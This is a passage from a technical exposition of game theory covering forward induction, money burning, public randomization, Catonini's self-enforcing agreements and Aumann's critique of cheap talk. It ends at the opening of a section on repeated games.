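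Hillas and Kohlberg defend Out in this game. Player 1 may stay out because of uncertainty about whether player 2 will play L or C. If player 1 assigned C a slightly higher probability, going In and playing D could be reasonable. Player 2 therefore has no reason to conclude from In that player 1 will play U. In the original game, by contrast, no belief could justify going In and playing B.

EFR supports Hillas and Kohlberg here, since it eliminates nothing in van Damme's game. U is the best reply to L, D to C, and Out to an even chance of L and C. Van Damme's criterion gives a sharper answer because it assumes that the players will coordinate on some equilibrium after In, and that player 1 relied on this when choosing In. That assumption is more plausible for players who have an established way of playing such games than for strangers.

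### Relevant strategies

Govindan and Wilson's *On Forward Induction* (2009) gave a general definition that deals with Bernheim's objection more directly by testing outcomes instead of single equilibria. If player 1 always stays out, nobody sees what player 2 would have done after In, so player 1 can know that the outcome is (2,2) without knowing that player 2 plans R.

Their definition uses weakly sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be optimal, given the player's beliefs, at every information set that the strategy does not exclude. If player 1 chooses Out, player 1's plan for play after In need not be optimal, and it represents what player 2 would expect player 1 to do there. A strategy is relevant for an outcome if it is an optimal reply in at least one weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome. To satisfy forward induction, an outcome must come from at least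 one weakly sequential equilibrium that meets a further condition on beliefs. Wherever relevant strategies could have led, a player who has to move must be certain that the others are using relevant strategies.

For the outcome (2,2), the test works as follows:

1. Out is a best choice for player 1 as long as player 2 plays L with probability at most 2/3.
2. At exactly 2/3, "In, then T" also yields 2, so it is relevant.
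3. "In, then B" yields at most 1, so it is never relevant.
4. A player 2 who sees In must therefore expect T and play L, which makes player 1 prefer In to Out.

Out therefore fails the test. Man points out that the test would not work if applied to the equilibrium (Out B, R) alone. Against R, "In, then T" yields nothing, so no strategy that goes In would be relevant, and player 2 could hold any belief.

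The test would also fail if it considered only subgame-perfect equilibria with the outcome (2,2). In those, player 2 plays L with probability 0 or 1/4, and "In, then T" is worth 0 or 3/4, so that strategy would not be relevant either. It becomes relevant only if player 1 can expect player 2 to play L with probability 2/3, a mixture that is not part of any equilibrium of the subgame. Player 2 could choose this mixture if she expected T with probability 3/4, but player 1 would strictly prefer T against it.

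Out satisfies Govindan and Wilson's definition in van Damme's game. U is relevant because player 1 could expect L with probability 2/3, and D is relevant because player 1 could expect C with the same probability. Player 2 can therefore assign U and D whatever probabilities keep her indifferent between L and C.

Man suggests that players should sometimes apply the test again, because once they have discarded some equilibria with the given outcome, fewer strategies may be optimal in those that remain. But each repetition requires them to share a more detailed theory of what everyone expects, and Man does not claim that such sophistication is always reasonable. Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, finds another gap. The definition allows players to consider a dominated strategy more likely than a strategy that dominates it, so Zheng proposes a stronger version.

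### Can we still solve a subgame by itself?

Subgame perfection lets us solve the end of a game first and use the result without asking how play got there. Man argues that forward induction conflicts with this practice. (B,R) is a strict equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game after In, meaning that each player would lose by switching alone, and most refinements would accept it if that game were played on its own. In the outside-option game, forward induction rejects it because player 1 gave up a payoff of 2 by choosing In. Man sees no good reason to require players to ignore this information by treating the subgame as a separate game.

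The result of the test, (T,L), is part of an SPE, so in this game forward induction selects one of the equilibria that backward induction allows. But forward induction can also weaken backward induction's predictions about an unreached subgame, as an example from Hillas and Kohlberg shows. Player 1 can stop with payoffs (3,3) or continue. Player 2 can then stop with (4,1) or return the move to player 1, who chooses between (2,2) and (0,0).

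Player 1 could promise to choose (2,2). Keeping the promise is better for both players, so in the SPE player 2 would rely on it and give the move back to player 1. Player 1 would then get only 2 by continuing, and so stops at once. The game's only stable set has the same outcome, but it also includes equilibria in which player 2 would stop with a probability of up to one half, apparently doubting the promise. Hillas and Kohlberg defend this by arguing that a rational player 1 would have stopped, so once player 1 has continued, player 2 no longer has to assume that player 1 is rational.

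Govindan and Wilson's test restores confidence in the promise. If player 2 would stop half the time, player 1 would get 3 on average by continuing and then choosing (2,2), the same as by stopping, so that plan is relevant. Continuing and then choosing (0,0) would yield at most 2, so that plan is not relevant. Player 2 must therefore expect (2,2) when called on to move, as in the SPE.

Man's version of forward induction does not always satisfy backward induction. But Man proves that every generic finite game has at least one outcome that satisfies forward induction and is a sequential-equilibrium outcome in every equivalent tree. Govindan and Wilson prove that in generic two-player games, any outcome that backward induction supports in every equivalent tree also satisfies forward induction. A theorist can therefore find outcomes that satisfy both, but not by solving each subgame in isolation.

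### Burning money without burning it

In the outside-option game, player 1 signals by giving up a sure payoff. Van Damme, and independently Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, studied games in which a player can instead publicly destroy some of their own payoff before play begins, which theorists call burning money.

Ben-Porath and Dekel's example is a coordination game in which (T,L) gives (5,1), (B,R) gives (1,5), and the other combinations give nothing. (They call player 1's actions U and D.) Before it starts, player 1 may burn 2 units while player 2 watches. Player 1's payoffs are then:

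| Player 1's plan | If player 2 plays L | If player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't burn, T** | 5 | 0 |
| **Don't burn, B** | 0 | 1 |
| **Burn, T** | 3 | −2 |
| **Burn, B** | −2 | −1 |

Player 2 can reply differently after burning and after not burning. The argument deletes plans in four steps:

1. Burning and then playing B yields at most −1, while not burning and playing B yields at least 0. Player 1 therefore never burns in order to play B.
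2. If player 2 sees player 1 burn, she expects T and plays L.
3. Player 1 can now count on getting 3 by burning and playing T. Not burning and playing B yields at most 1, so player 1 drops that plan too.
4. If player 2 sees that player 1 has not burned anything, she again expects T and plays L.

Player 1 thus gets 5 and burns nothing. Having the option to burn money is enough to secure player 1's favorite equilibrium. Shimoji (2002) shows in *On forward induction in money-burning games* that EFR gives the same unique outcome in this class of games.

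The inference from burning is fairly natural, since only one plan could justify the cost. It is harder to accept that player 2 should draw the same conclusion when player 1 does nothing. A player who never thought of burning money would also do nothing, and might well play B. Player 2 can rule this out only if she believes that player 1 considered burning, worked out how she would respond and saw that burning would bring a payoff of 3. Ben-Porath and Dekel acknowledge that "signaling" is not quite the right word, because player 2 infers the plan from the fact that player 1 could have sent a signal. They also cite the economist Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people do not see some costly acts, such as burning money, as relevant to the game.

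The equilibrium version of the argument makes it easier to see why player 2 can infer something from player 1 not burning. Suppose the players expect player 1 not to burn and then to get 1 from (B,R). Burning would be a surprise that only a plan to play T could justify, so this equilibrium fails. Now suppose they expect player 1 to burn and then get 3 from (T,L). Not burning is now the surprise, so player 2 can draw an inference from it. Player 1 would not give up an expected 3 to get 1 from B, so player 2 should expect T. This equilibrium therefore fails too, leaving only the one in which player 1 gets 5 without burning.

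The deletion argument also has a formal weakness, in that its result depends on the order in which one deletes weakly dominated strategies. Wolitzky, who calls the argument slick, notes this in a similar example. Ben-Porath and Dekel avoid the problem by deleting all of a player's weakly dominated strategies whenever they delete any.

Under this rule, they prove a general result for finite two-player games. If player 1 has a unique favorite outcome that is a strict equilibrium, and can burn any number of sufficiently small units, only that outcome survives, with nothing burned. Being able to burn only one fixed amount may not be enough. In their example, (T,L) gives both players 90 and (B,R) gives both 72. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 40 by randomizing without burning, so player 2 can infer a plan to play T only from a burn of at least 32. But a player who burns 32 gets at most 58,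 which is less than the 72 from (B,R), so the argument cannot rule out (B,R).

If burning is in units of 10, player 1 can use a series of threats to burn, starting with 40. Burning 40 and playing B would yield at most 32, less than the guaranteed 40, so a player who burns 40 must plan to play T and gets 50. Burning 30 and playing B would yield at most 42, less than 50, so a player who burns 30 must also plan to play T and gets 60. By the same reasoning, burning 20 yields 70 and burning 10 yields 80. Burning nothing and playing B yields at most 72, less than 80, so player 2 expects T when player 1 burns nothing.

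This assumes that only player 1 can burn money. If the players can burn one after the other, the player who can burn last has the advantage. Ben-Porath and Dekel show that this also undermines the message sent by giving up an outside option. In the outside-option game, suppose that after In, player 2 can burn 1.5 before they both choose. Burning makes sense for player 2 only if she plans to play R and hopes for 3, which would leave her with 1.5. Player 1 should therefore respond to burning with B. So even if In shows that player 1 wants to play T, player 2 can burn and get 1.5 instead of the 1 she would get from (T,L). Player 1 would then get 1, and therefore stays out.

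### A coin toss that everyone can see

Gul and Pearce (1996), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, argue that forward induction is much weaker than it seems, even if nobody can answer the signal. Their example has a sure payoff of 7 and a coordination game with payoffs of (10,1) and (1,10), but the argument also works in the outside-option game with a fair coin.

Suppose that if player 1 goes In, both players see a coin toss before they choose. They play (T,L) after heads and (B,R) after tails. Both are equilibria, so neither player wants to deviate once the coin has landed. Going In gives player 1 a payoff of 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected payoff is 2, the same as the payoff from Out. Player 1 is therefore willing to stay out.

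If player 1 goes In anyway, player 2 no longer has to conclude that player 1 will play T. Player 1 may have been indifferent and may intend to follow the coin, so after tails player 2 can expect B and play R. This makes player 1's promise to play B believable again, as long as it applies only after tails. The toss has to come after player 1's decision, because if player 1 saw tails first, the players would be in the original game, in which giving up 2 to play B makes no sense.

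Gul and Pearce study finite games with separate periods, where the players know everything that happened in earlier periods and see a public random signal at the start of each one. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of such a game also results from an equilibrium that passes their forward-induction test. An equilibrium fails this test if some deviation would make the deviating player strictly worse off under the expected continuation but strictly better off under another subgame-perfect continuation.

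Gul and Pearce chose a test that rejects equilibria very readily, to make their result stronger. Without a public signal, the test would even reject the incumbents' promise to fight together. Player 1 gets 0 from entering if both fight but 3 if both accommodate, so entry could supposedly persuade them to switch. Gul and Pearce doubt this kind of inference when the deviator has no further move. Player 1's entry can reveal a belief about the incumbents but not a plan, and the incumbents have little reason to care about that belief.

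Gul and Pearce respond to the possible objection that player 2 should prefer to explain In by a real gain for player 1 rather than by indifference. They let player 1 go In with a small probability, say 1%, which is still an equilibrium because player 1 is indifferent. Player 2 now expects to see In occasionally, so there is no surprise to interpret, and the outcome is still (2,2) 99% of the time. Gul and Pearce prove a general version of this result for generic payoffs.

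They regard public signals as a normal part of the environment, which theorists omit from their descriptions along with the private devices that players use to randomize. More fundamentally, they argue that forward induction gets its power from gaps between the payoffs that a subgame's equilibria can provide. Without the coin, player 1's expected payoff from going In can be 3, 1 or 3/4, but not 2. Like the coin, repeated play between patient players or free communication between stages can fill such gaps.

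Govindan and Robson (1998), in *Forward induction, public randomization, and admissibility*, reply that Gul and Pearce's equilibrium depends on a weakly dominated (inadmissible) strategy. The coin-toss version has the same flaw. Going In and playing T after heads and B after tails yields 2 on average if player 2 always follows the coin and less otherwise, while Out yields 2 for certain. Player 2 is supposed to infer this plan from In, but player 1 would never choose it if he had the slightest doubt that she would follow the coin. Govindan and Robson add that Gul and Pearce's results do not hold under admissibility even if one considers all equilibria.

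In the outside-option game itself, however, a different signal can support Out without a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose the signal is red with probability 5/9 and blue otherwise. After red, the players choose (T,L), worth 3 to player 1. After blue, they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 3/4. Going In is again worth 2 on average. But a player 1 who plans T after red and B after blue could now get up to 19/9, or about 2.1, if player 2 played R after blue. Out therefore does not dominate this plan, and player 2 can again expect B some of the time.

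## Non-binding agreements and promises made for after a breach

Equilibrium refinements assume that players already expect the same equilibrium. Players can come to share this expectation by talking before play begins. Catonini (2021), in *Self-enforcing Agreements and Forward Induction Reasoning*, studies players who agree on how to play, know the agreement is non-binding, and then work out whether to believe it. If someone breaks it, the others treat the breach as deliberate and ask what the deviator hoped to gain. When players reason this way, agreements cannot secure some outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria (SPE), but they can secure some outcomes that no SPE produces.

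### When players can believe an agreement

The working-paper version, Catonini (2019), *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, treats an agreement as a set of plans for each player, from which the others expect that player to choose. A plan covers every point of the game that can be reached while the player follows it but, unlike a strategy, leaves out what the player would do after departing from it. An agreement can also leave open how players will respond to someone else's breach, as when two people settle on an outcome but find it awkward to discuss cheating. Catonini assumes that the players talk only before the game, make no secret side agreements, and do not agree to randomize.

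Catonini tests an agreement with a procedure called selective rationalizability. It builds on extensive-form rationalizability (EFR), in which players explain each other's moves as rational choices for as long as they can:

1. Start with the plans that survive EFR.
2. Keep those that are optimal for a player who believes, for as long as the observed moves allow, that the others are following the agreement.
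3. Keep those that are optimal for a player who also believes, again for as long as possible, that the others' plans survived the previous step. Repeat this until no more plans drop out.

An agreement is credible if at least one plan survives for every player. A credible agreement is self-enforcing if the surviving plans can produce only outcomes that the players can reach while keeping to the agreement. An outcome is implementable if some self-enforcing agreement leads only to that outcome. Players may therefore comply with a merely credible agreement, but they are sure to comply with a self-enforcing one, at least on the path of play.

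After a breach, the other players may have to give up one of their beliefs, and the outcome depends on which one they give up. *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings* (Catonini, 2017) shows this with a bribery example. Ann can leave a public official, Bob, alone, for payoffs of (0,0), or offer him a bribe. Bob can report her, for (−2,0), or accept. If he accepts, Ann either carries out her scheme, for (1,1), or repents and goes to a prosecutor, for (−1,−3). Bob announces in advance that he would report any bribe.

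If Ann offers a bribe anyway, Bob cannot believe both that she is rational and that she took his announcement seriously. Under selective rationalizability, he keeps the belief that she is rational. He concludes that she expected him to accept and will go through with her scheme, so he accepts and gets 1 instead of 0. His threat is therefore not credible. If he instead kept the belief that Ann took his announcement seriously, he would have to conclude that she was irrational and might go to the prosecutor. Reporting her would then be reasonable, and his threat would be credible. Catonini thinks this second response suits a firmly established convention that officials are incorruptible, whereas Ann may simply not have believed a mere announcement.

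### An agreement that beats the only SPE

In the working paper's opening game, Ann and Bob first move simultaneously:

| | Bob plays W | Bob plays E |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays N** | 3, 3 | second stage |
| **Ann plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If they play N and E, they move simultaneously once more:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

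The second stage has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because Ann prefers U against L and D against R, while Bob prefers R against U and L against D. Suppose Ann plays U with probability *p*. Bob expects 6 − 5*p* from L and 5 − 3*p* from R, which are equal when *p* = 1/2. If Bob plays L with probability *q*, Ann expects 2 − *q* from U and 3 − 3*q* from D, which are equal when *q* = 1/2. In the only equilibrium, each player therefore chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the expected payoffs are 1.5 for Ann and 3.5 for Bob.

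If Ann plays N, Bob prefers E, which gives him 3.5, to W, which gives him 3. He also prefers E if Ann plays S. Ann's best reply to E is S, which gives her 2 instead of 1.5. The only SPE therefore gives each of them 2, although both would get 3 from (N,W).

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on (N,W), and Ann adds that she will play U if Bob plays E. Against U, Bob can get at most 2 by breaking the agreement, so he has no reason to break it if he believes her. SPE does not allow this threat because it requires them to predict each other correctly even after the breach. If Bob knew that Ann would play U, he would play R, and Ann, knowing this, would switch to D.

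Catonini's players do not have to agree about what follows a breach. If Bob plays E, Ann concludes that he did not believe her threat to play U. He may have expected her to play D and be planning to play L in the hope of getting 6. U is Ann's best reply to L, so she has a good reason to carry out the threat. Bob can work this out beforehand and keep to W, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

What the agreement covers makes a difference:

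| Agreement | Ann's surviving plans | Bob's surviving plans | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N,W), with U after E | N, then U or D | W | Self-enforcing |
| The same, and Bob promises L after E | N, then U | W | Self-enforcing |
| (N,W), with nothing said about E | N, then U or D | W; E, then L; E, then R | Credible only |
| (S,E), with nothing said about N | S | E, and L if Ann plays N | Self-enforcing |

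The last agreement holds without any explicit threat. If Ann expects E, she has a reason to play N only if she plans to play D and thinks Bob will play R with a probability of at least 2/3. Bob can therefore infer from N that Ann plans to play D and reply with L, which makes N a bad choice for her.

The first row shows how much the agreement on (3,3) depends on Bob trusting Ann. After E, Ann may think that Bob is planning L, but she may also think that he is planning R, in which case she should play D. Bob does better with E than with W unless he thinks Ann will play U with a probability of at least 2/3. Ann's reasoning after a breach gives him no reason to think U is that likely, so he has to trust her promise to play it. The theory shows that this trust is consistent with everything he believes about her rationality.

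### Trusting someone who has just broken an agreement

Bob's promise in the second row removes Ann's doubt, since she is sure to play U if she expects L. But Bob would have to keep that promise after breaking the agreement that contained it, and Ann would have to believe him then. Catonini therefore regards the extra certainty as only an apparent advantage.

An SPE always includes such promises, because a strategy has to cover what a player does after deviating from it. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that theorists usually interpret a strategy in one way and apply it in another. He endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make the plan optimal. On this view, the part of the strategy that follows a player's own deviation describes what others would expect that player to do. When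 people make an agreement, this part becomes a promise by the deviator that the others have to trust.

In the outside-option game, the SPE in which player 1 stays out for a sure payoff of 2 includes a plan to play B after going In. If the players agreed to this equilibrium, player 1 would be promising, "I will stay out, but if I break my word, I will play B." Player 2 has no reason to believe the second half of this promise, because player 1 gives up 2 by going In and can get at most 1 from B.

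A threat can survive even if the deviator's promise does not. Catonini shows this with a game in which Ann and Bob get (6,6) from (N,W), (0,0) from (S,W) and (2,2) from (S,E), and move on to the following stage after (N,E):

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 9, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann plays M** | 0, 5 | 9, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 7 | 0, 7 | 1, 8 |

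The only equilibrium of this stage is (D,R), so in the only SPE Ann plays S, Bob plays E, and each gets 2. Ann's SPE strategy also has her play D if she breaks the agreement by choosing N. But D gives her at most 1, so she would not give up the 2 she expected from S in order to play it. If she chooses N, she must be hoping for 9 from U or M. Bob cannot tell which, and if he thinks them equally likely, he expects 2.5 from either L or C and a sure 3 from R. He can therefore still deter Ann by threatening R, though his reason for playing it has nothing to do with the D in her SPE strategy.

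Ann and Bob can also secure (6,6). Ann only has to promise to answer E with U or M, without saying which. Bob would then get at most 5 by breaking the agreement.

Catonini's alternative to SPE is the self-enforcing set, which requires no promises about what players would do after their own breach. It is a set of plans for each player that meets three conditions. A player who expects the others to stay within the set must strictly prefer to stay on its paths. Each plan must be optimal for a player who expects the others to follow the set until their moves are inconsistent with it, and then to follow some EFR plan. Finally, the plans must remain reasonable when players use this kind of reasoning to predict what a deviator will do.

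For two players, the test for a single outcome is much simpler. An outcome is implementable if and only if it results from a Nash equilibrium in which both players use plans that survive EFR and every best reply to either player's plan leads to that outcome. The players can secure the outcome by agreeing on the equilibrium. Catonini derives the Nash condition from the players' reasoning instead of assuming it, and the derivation does not require equilibrium in unreached subgames.

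The theorem applies to the earlier two-player games. In the outside-option game, only (T,L) passes, because staying out does not survive EFR. In Selten's market example, the incumbent cannot keep player 1 out by threatening to fight, because fighting is never a best reply to entry.

In the trust game where player 2 gets 2 from either reply, the agreement (trust, return) fails the strictness requirement because player 2 would do equally well by taking everything. Player 2 may keep the promise, so the agreement is credible, but it is not self-enforcing. The agreement (keep, take) meets the requirement, since player 1 strictly prefers to keep when expecting player 2 to take, and player 2's plan then doesn't affect the outcome. This is the opposite of Tranæs's result for the version in which keeping gives (1,1). Tranæs assumes that player 2 will use a promise if player 2 loses nothing by keeping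 it, while Catonini asks whether player 2 would have a reason to keep it.

### Threats against an entrant

Catonini's main economic example has an incumbent, firm 1, trying to talk a rival, firm 2, out of entering its market. If firm 2 enters, both firms set prices simultaneously. Over the relevant range, each firm sells 24 units minus its own price plus its rival's price. Each firm also chooses between two technologies without seeing the other's choice. One costs 48 per unit, and the other has a fixed cost of 1,152 but no cost per unit.

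A firm that expects its rival to charge less than 48 on average does best with the per-unit technology and a price of 36 plus half the rival's expected price. A firm that expects more than 48 should use the fixed-cost technology and charge 12 plus half the rival's expected price. Each firm therefore wants to charge a high price if its rival's price is low, and a low price if its rival's is high. After entry, this leads to three equilibria:

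| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 2's profit before the entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 40 | 448 |
| 36 or 60, equally likely | 36 or 60, equally likely | 144 |
| 40 | 56 | 64 |

The working paper lists 40 and 56 as the randomized prices, but the best replies to an average price of 48 are 36 and 60. If we don't assume equilibrium, each firm can justify any price from 36 to 42 with the fixed-cost technology and any price from 54 to 60 with the per-unit technology. Even if firm 1 charges 36, firm 2 can earn 36, so firm 2 always enters if entry costs less than 36.

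When entry costs between 144 and 448, SPE is too permissive, because firm 2 stays out in two of the three equilibria. Suppose entry costs 300. Firm 2 then gains from entering only if it expects firm 1 to charge more than about 52, and with that expectation it will use the fixed-cost technology and charge between 38 and 42. Firm 1 can infer this from firm 2's decision to pay for entry, as in the outside-option game, and its best reply is to charge at least 55. Because this is above 52, firm 2 enters.

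When the entry cost is between 64 and 144, one SPE still deters entry, with firm 1 charging 40 and firm 2 charging 56. But firm 2's price of 56 is another promise that applies only if the firm making it breaks the agreement, in this case by entering. If entry costs 72.25, for example, firm 2 must expect firm 1 to charge at least 41 for entry to be worthwhile. Firm 2 must then plan to charge at least 56.5 if it enters with the per-unit technology, or at most 42 if it enters with the other technology. A sensible entrant would not charge 56 in either case, so the complete agreement is not credible.

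Firm 1's threat to charge 40 is nevertheless credible by itself. Firm 1 might think, for example, that an entrant will charge 57 with probability 16/17 and 40 otherwise. The entrant's average price is then 56, and firm 1's best reply is 40. The threat is credible because firm 1 is unsure what the entrant will do, but an SPE that fixes the entrant's price at 56 excludes this uncertainty.

Firm 1 can do better by announcing only that it will use the fixed-cost technology, without naming a price. If firm 2 believes this, it expects firm 1 to charge between 36 and 42. Firm 2 might still enter if it expects a price between 41 and 42, in which case it would charge between 56.5 and 57. Firm 1 can anticipate this, and its best reply is to charge between 40.25 and 40.5. Firm 2 can work out that reply and stays out, because it would need to expect a price of at least 41 to enter. Catonini adds that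 stating a future price may be illegal, so a vaguer announcement also has a practical advantage.

Announcing a price of exactly 40 would not give firm 1 this guidance. Firm 2 would not enter if it believed the announcement, so firm 1 would learn from its entry only that firm 2 had not believed it. Firm 1 could then justify any price from 36 to 42 or from 54 to 60. Firm 2 would have to rely on firm 1's word, as Bob relies on Ann's in the opening game.

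**If the entry cost is between 36 and 64**, SPE is now too restrictive, because firm 2 enters in all three equilibria. Suppose entry costs 49. Firm 2 then enters only if it expects firm 1 to charge at least 38. Firm 1 can threaten to charge 37, which would leave firm 2 with about 42 before the entry cost. That price is firm 1's best reply if it thinks an entrant is equally likely to charge 40 or 60. A rational entrant could charge 40 if it expected firm 1 to charge 56, or 60 if it expected firm 1 to charge 48. The threat is therefore credible and keeps firm 2 out.

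Whether it is also persuasive depends on how well firm 2 thinks firm 1 can predict its play. If similar firms have met in many such markets and know how these contests usually end, firm 1 would probably be less uncertain. Catonini's analysis better fits a first encounter, where neither firm has an established way of playing after entry.

### When several players must carry out a threat

With more than two players, those who punish a deviator must also be able to rely on each other. In the earlier example with two incumbents, player 1 gains from entering only if both accommodate. Each incumbent gets 1 if both fight, 2 if both accommodate, and 0 if they choose differently.

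If the incumbents announced that one would fight and the other would accommodate, they would deter entry, and nobody could gain by switching plans while player 1 stayed out. But an incumbent who believed the announcement would want to match the other, so neither would carry out its part. A Nash equilibrium in plans that survive EFR is therefore no longer enough to make an agreement self-enforcing. An agreement that both will fight is self-enforcing, because each has a reason to fight if it believes the other will. Both incumbents would gain by abandoning this agreement after entry, but in Catonini's theory this does not matter because the players talk only beforehand.

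Sometimes the players who would have to carry out a threat need to leave part of the agreement open. One of Catonini's examples has an arms manufacturer, Dave, who can stir up a conflict between two other players, Ann and Bob. Once he has done so, those two each decide whether to arm, while Cleo, a superpower, simultaneously decides whether to intervene. Dave would regret instigating the conflict if she intervened. Cleo gains from intervening only if exactly one of Ann and Bob arms, but if she intervenes, each of them wants to do what the other does. So no agreement that specifies what all three will do can credibly deter Dave, even if it allows randomization, and he instigates the conflict in the only SPE. Cleo can still deter him by threatening to intervene while Ann and Bob say nothing about what they will do. Each of them could then reasonably arm or not, so Cleo can expect exactly one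 of them to arm.

If a game has more than two players and more than two stages, one breach can also trigger another, and a promise by the deviator may then be necessary. Catonini's example is a university department whose dean, Ann, wants Bob to accept a contract renewal. If he does, the payoffs to Ann, Bob and their colleague Cleo are (6,3,3). If Bob looks for another job instead, Ann decides whether to close his position while Cleo decides whether to look for a job too:

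| | Cleo stays | Cleo looks for a job |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps the position open** | 5, 4, 3 | final stage |
| **Ann closes it** | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 6 |

In the final stage, Ann chooses whether to hire someone new, while Bob and Cleo each choose whether to leave. Hiring gives Ann a payoff of 1. Not hiring gives her 3, or 0 if both Bob and Cleo leave. Bob and Cleo each get 2 by leaving. Staying gives each of them at least 4 if Ann does not hire and at most 1 if she does.

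Ann wants to threaten to close Bob's position, which would leave him with 2 instead of 3. She would carry this out only if she expected Cleo to look for a job and the final stage to go badly. Suppose they agree on that but say nothing about what Bob would do after turning down the renewal. If Ann then keeps the position open, Cleo can reason that if Ann had expected her to look for a job, keeping it open meant giving up 2, while hiring would bring Ann only 1. Cleo concludes that Ann plans not to hire, so she stays. But if Cleo will stay, Ann can get 3 by keeping the position open, so her threat to close it is not credible.

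Bob can make the threat credible by promising that if he looks for a job, he will eventually leave. If Cleo is expected to leave as well, keeping the position open would give Ann at most 1, so Ann would close the position if she believed the agreement. If she keeps it open, Cleo concludes that Ann doubted the agreement, perhaps because Ann expected Cleo not to look for a job. Cleo can then expect Ann to hire and can keep her own promise to leave.

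Bob's promise thus helps to deter his own breach. This may suit him if he wants the agreement to work, since he is better off with the renewal than with Ann's threatened response. If that seems implausible, Catonini suggests treating the promise as a belief that Ann and Cleo share about Bob. Agreements that add such promises are called tight agreements, and Catonini proves that in finite games they can implement every implementable outcome. The players therefore never need to be vague about the outcome they want, though they may have to be vague about what would follow a breach.

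### What a breach says about trust

Under selective rationalizability, the other players conclude from a breach that the deviator doubted some part of the agreement, but they are free to decide which part. Catonini also considers players who assume that the deviator expected everyone else to keep to the agreed path and doubted only the threats. Under this assumption, agreements can implement fewer outcomes.

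For example, Ann and Bob face the same task twice. Each time, they get 2 each if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, the worker gets 1 and the other gets 3. They agree that only Bob will work the first time and only Ann the second, so each expects 4 in total. If Ann breaks the agreement, they will still follow the same plan for the second task.

Now suppose Ann works on the first task. If Bob thinks she expected him to work, she has given up 1. She can end up with more than 4 only by letting him do the second task alone, which gives her a total of 5. Bob should therefore expect her not to work, so he should do the task himself. Ann can anticipate this, so she gains by breaking the agreement, which is no longer credible even though it is an SPE. But if Bob can suppose that Ann had not trusted him to do the first task, he can expect her to work again. He can then leave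 the second task to her as agreed, and the agreement holds.

The distinction matters most when one side promises a reward for compliance. Suppose firm 1 offers to cooperate with firm 2 in another market if firm 2 stays out of this one. If firm 2 enters anyway, it may have doubted either the threat of a low price or the promise of cooperation. In the second case, entry does not show that firm 2 expects to do well in the price contest. Catonini notes that the earlier conclusions about entry still hold if both firms commonly believe that entry would signal disbelief in the threat rather than the promise.

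Players could also give up their belief in each other's rationality before they give up the agreement, as Bob does in the second version of the bribery story. Catonini proves that this makes at least as many outcomes implementable. Firm 1 could then keep firm 2 out even when entry costs 300, because firm 1 would regard an entrant as irrational and no longer infer a low price from the entry. The theory's predictions therefore depend on which belief players give up first. In the entry game, selective rationalizability seems the better choice, because firm 2 has an obvious reason to doubt an incumbent's announcement.

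### Would they say it anyway?

All these results concern whether players can go on believing an agreement, and they leave open why anyone would believe it to begin with. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His example, as Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, presents it, is a game with simultaneous moves:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
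|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria, and both players prefer (B,B). If they agree to play (B,B), neither can gain by breaking the agreement alone, so it is self-enforcing by Catonini's definition. But B is risky, because it is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will play B with probability above 7/8.

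Aumann argues that the agreement gives neither player a reason to be so confident. Each player wants the other to play B whatever they mean to play themselves, since they get 9 instead of 0 if they play B and 8 instead of 7 if they play A. Both would therefore agree to (B,B), and the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Catonini acknowledges that Aumann argues against the usual view of Nash equilibria as self-enforcing, but does not model the conversation in which the players reach their agreement.

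The objection depends on the payoffs. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, contrast Aumann's game with one in which A is completely safe. If A always gave 7, a player who meant to play A would get the same payoff whatever the other did, and so would gain nothing by promising B. The promise could then be informative. The same is true in the outside-option game if player 1 announces a plan to go In and play T. A player 1 who means to stay out gets 2 whatever player 2 plans, and so has no reason to lie.

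Catonini's more surprising agreements are less secure. In the opening game, W gives Ann 3 and no outcome after E gives her more, so she has as much reason to threaten U if she would actually answer E with D as she has if she means the threat. Bob also has a reason to promise W when he plans to play E and then L, if he thinks Ann is likely enough to respond with D. An incumbent benefits from keeping its rival out whatever price it would charge after entry, so it would announce a low price regardless. A player who makes one of these threats could have a reason to carry it out, but making the threat is little evidence that the player will.

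Charness reports two replies to Aumann from the economist Joseph Farrell. In 1988, Farrell found the argument compelling if players choose their action before sending their message, but "rather unclear" if they send the message first. A player who has not yet chosen may consider what to do if the other believes the message, and the better choice is then B. In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still lead players to (B,B). John Harsanyi, who had developed a theory of equilibrium selection with Selten, had given priority to equilibria that are better for everyone. In 1995, he wrote that Aumann's argument had helped persuade him to drop that criterion.

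Charness considers both positions internally consistent. Each player is right to ignore the agreement if they expect the other to ignore it, and right to rely on it if they expect the other to rely on it. Aumann shows that a self-interested player's words need not persuade players who ignore such agreements to start relying on them, but he does not show that people who already trust them are wrong to do so.

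## Promised rewards and punishments in repeated games

People who will deal with each other again can give each other a reason to keep promises. Each can offer to cooperate later if the other keeps a promise now, and threaten to stop cooperating if the other breaks it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) can include such plans if both the reward and the punishment are equilibria of the remaining game.

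Mehmet Ismail's *Credible equilibrium* has a small example. Two players play this game twice, choosing simultaneously each time, and see the first result before they choose again:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
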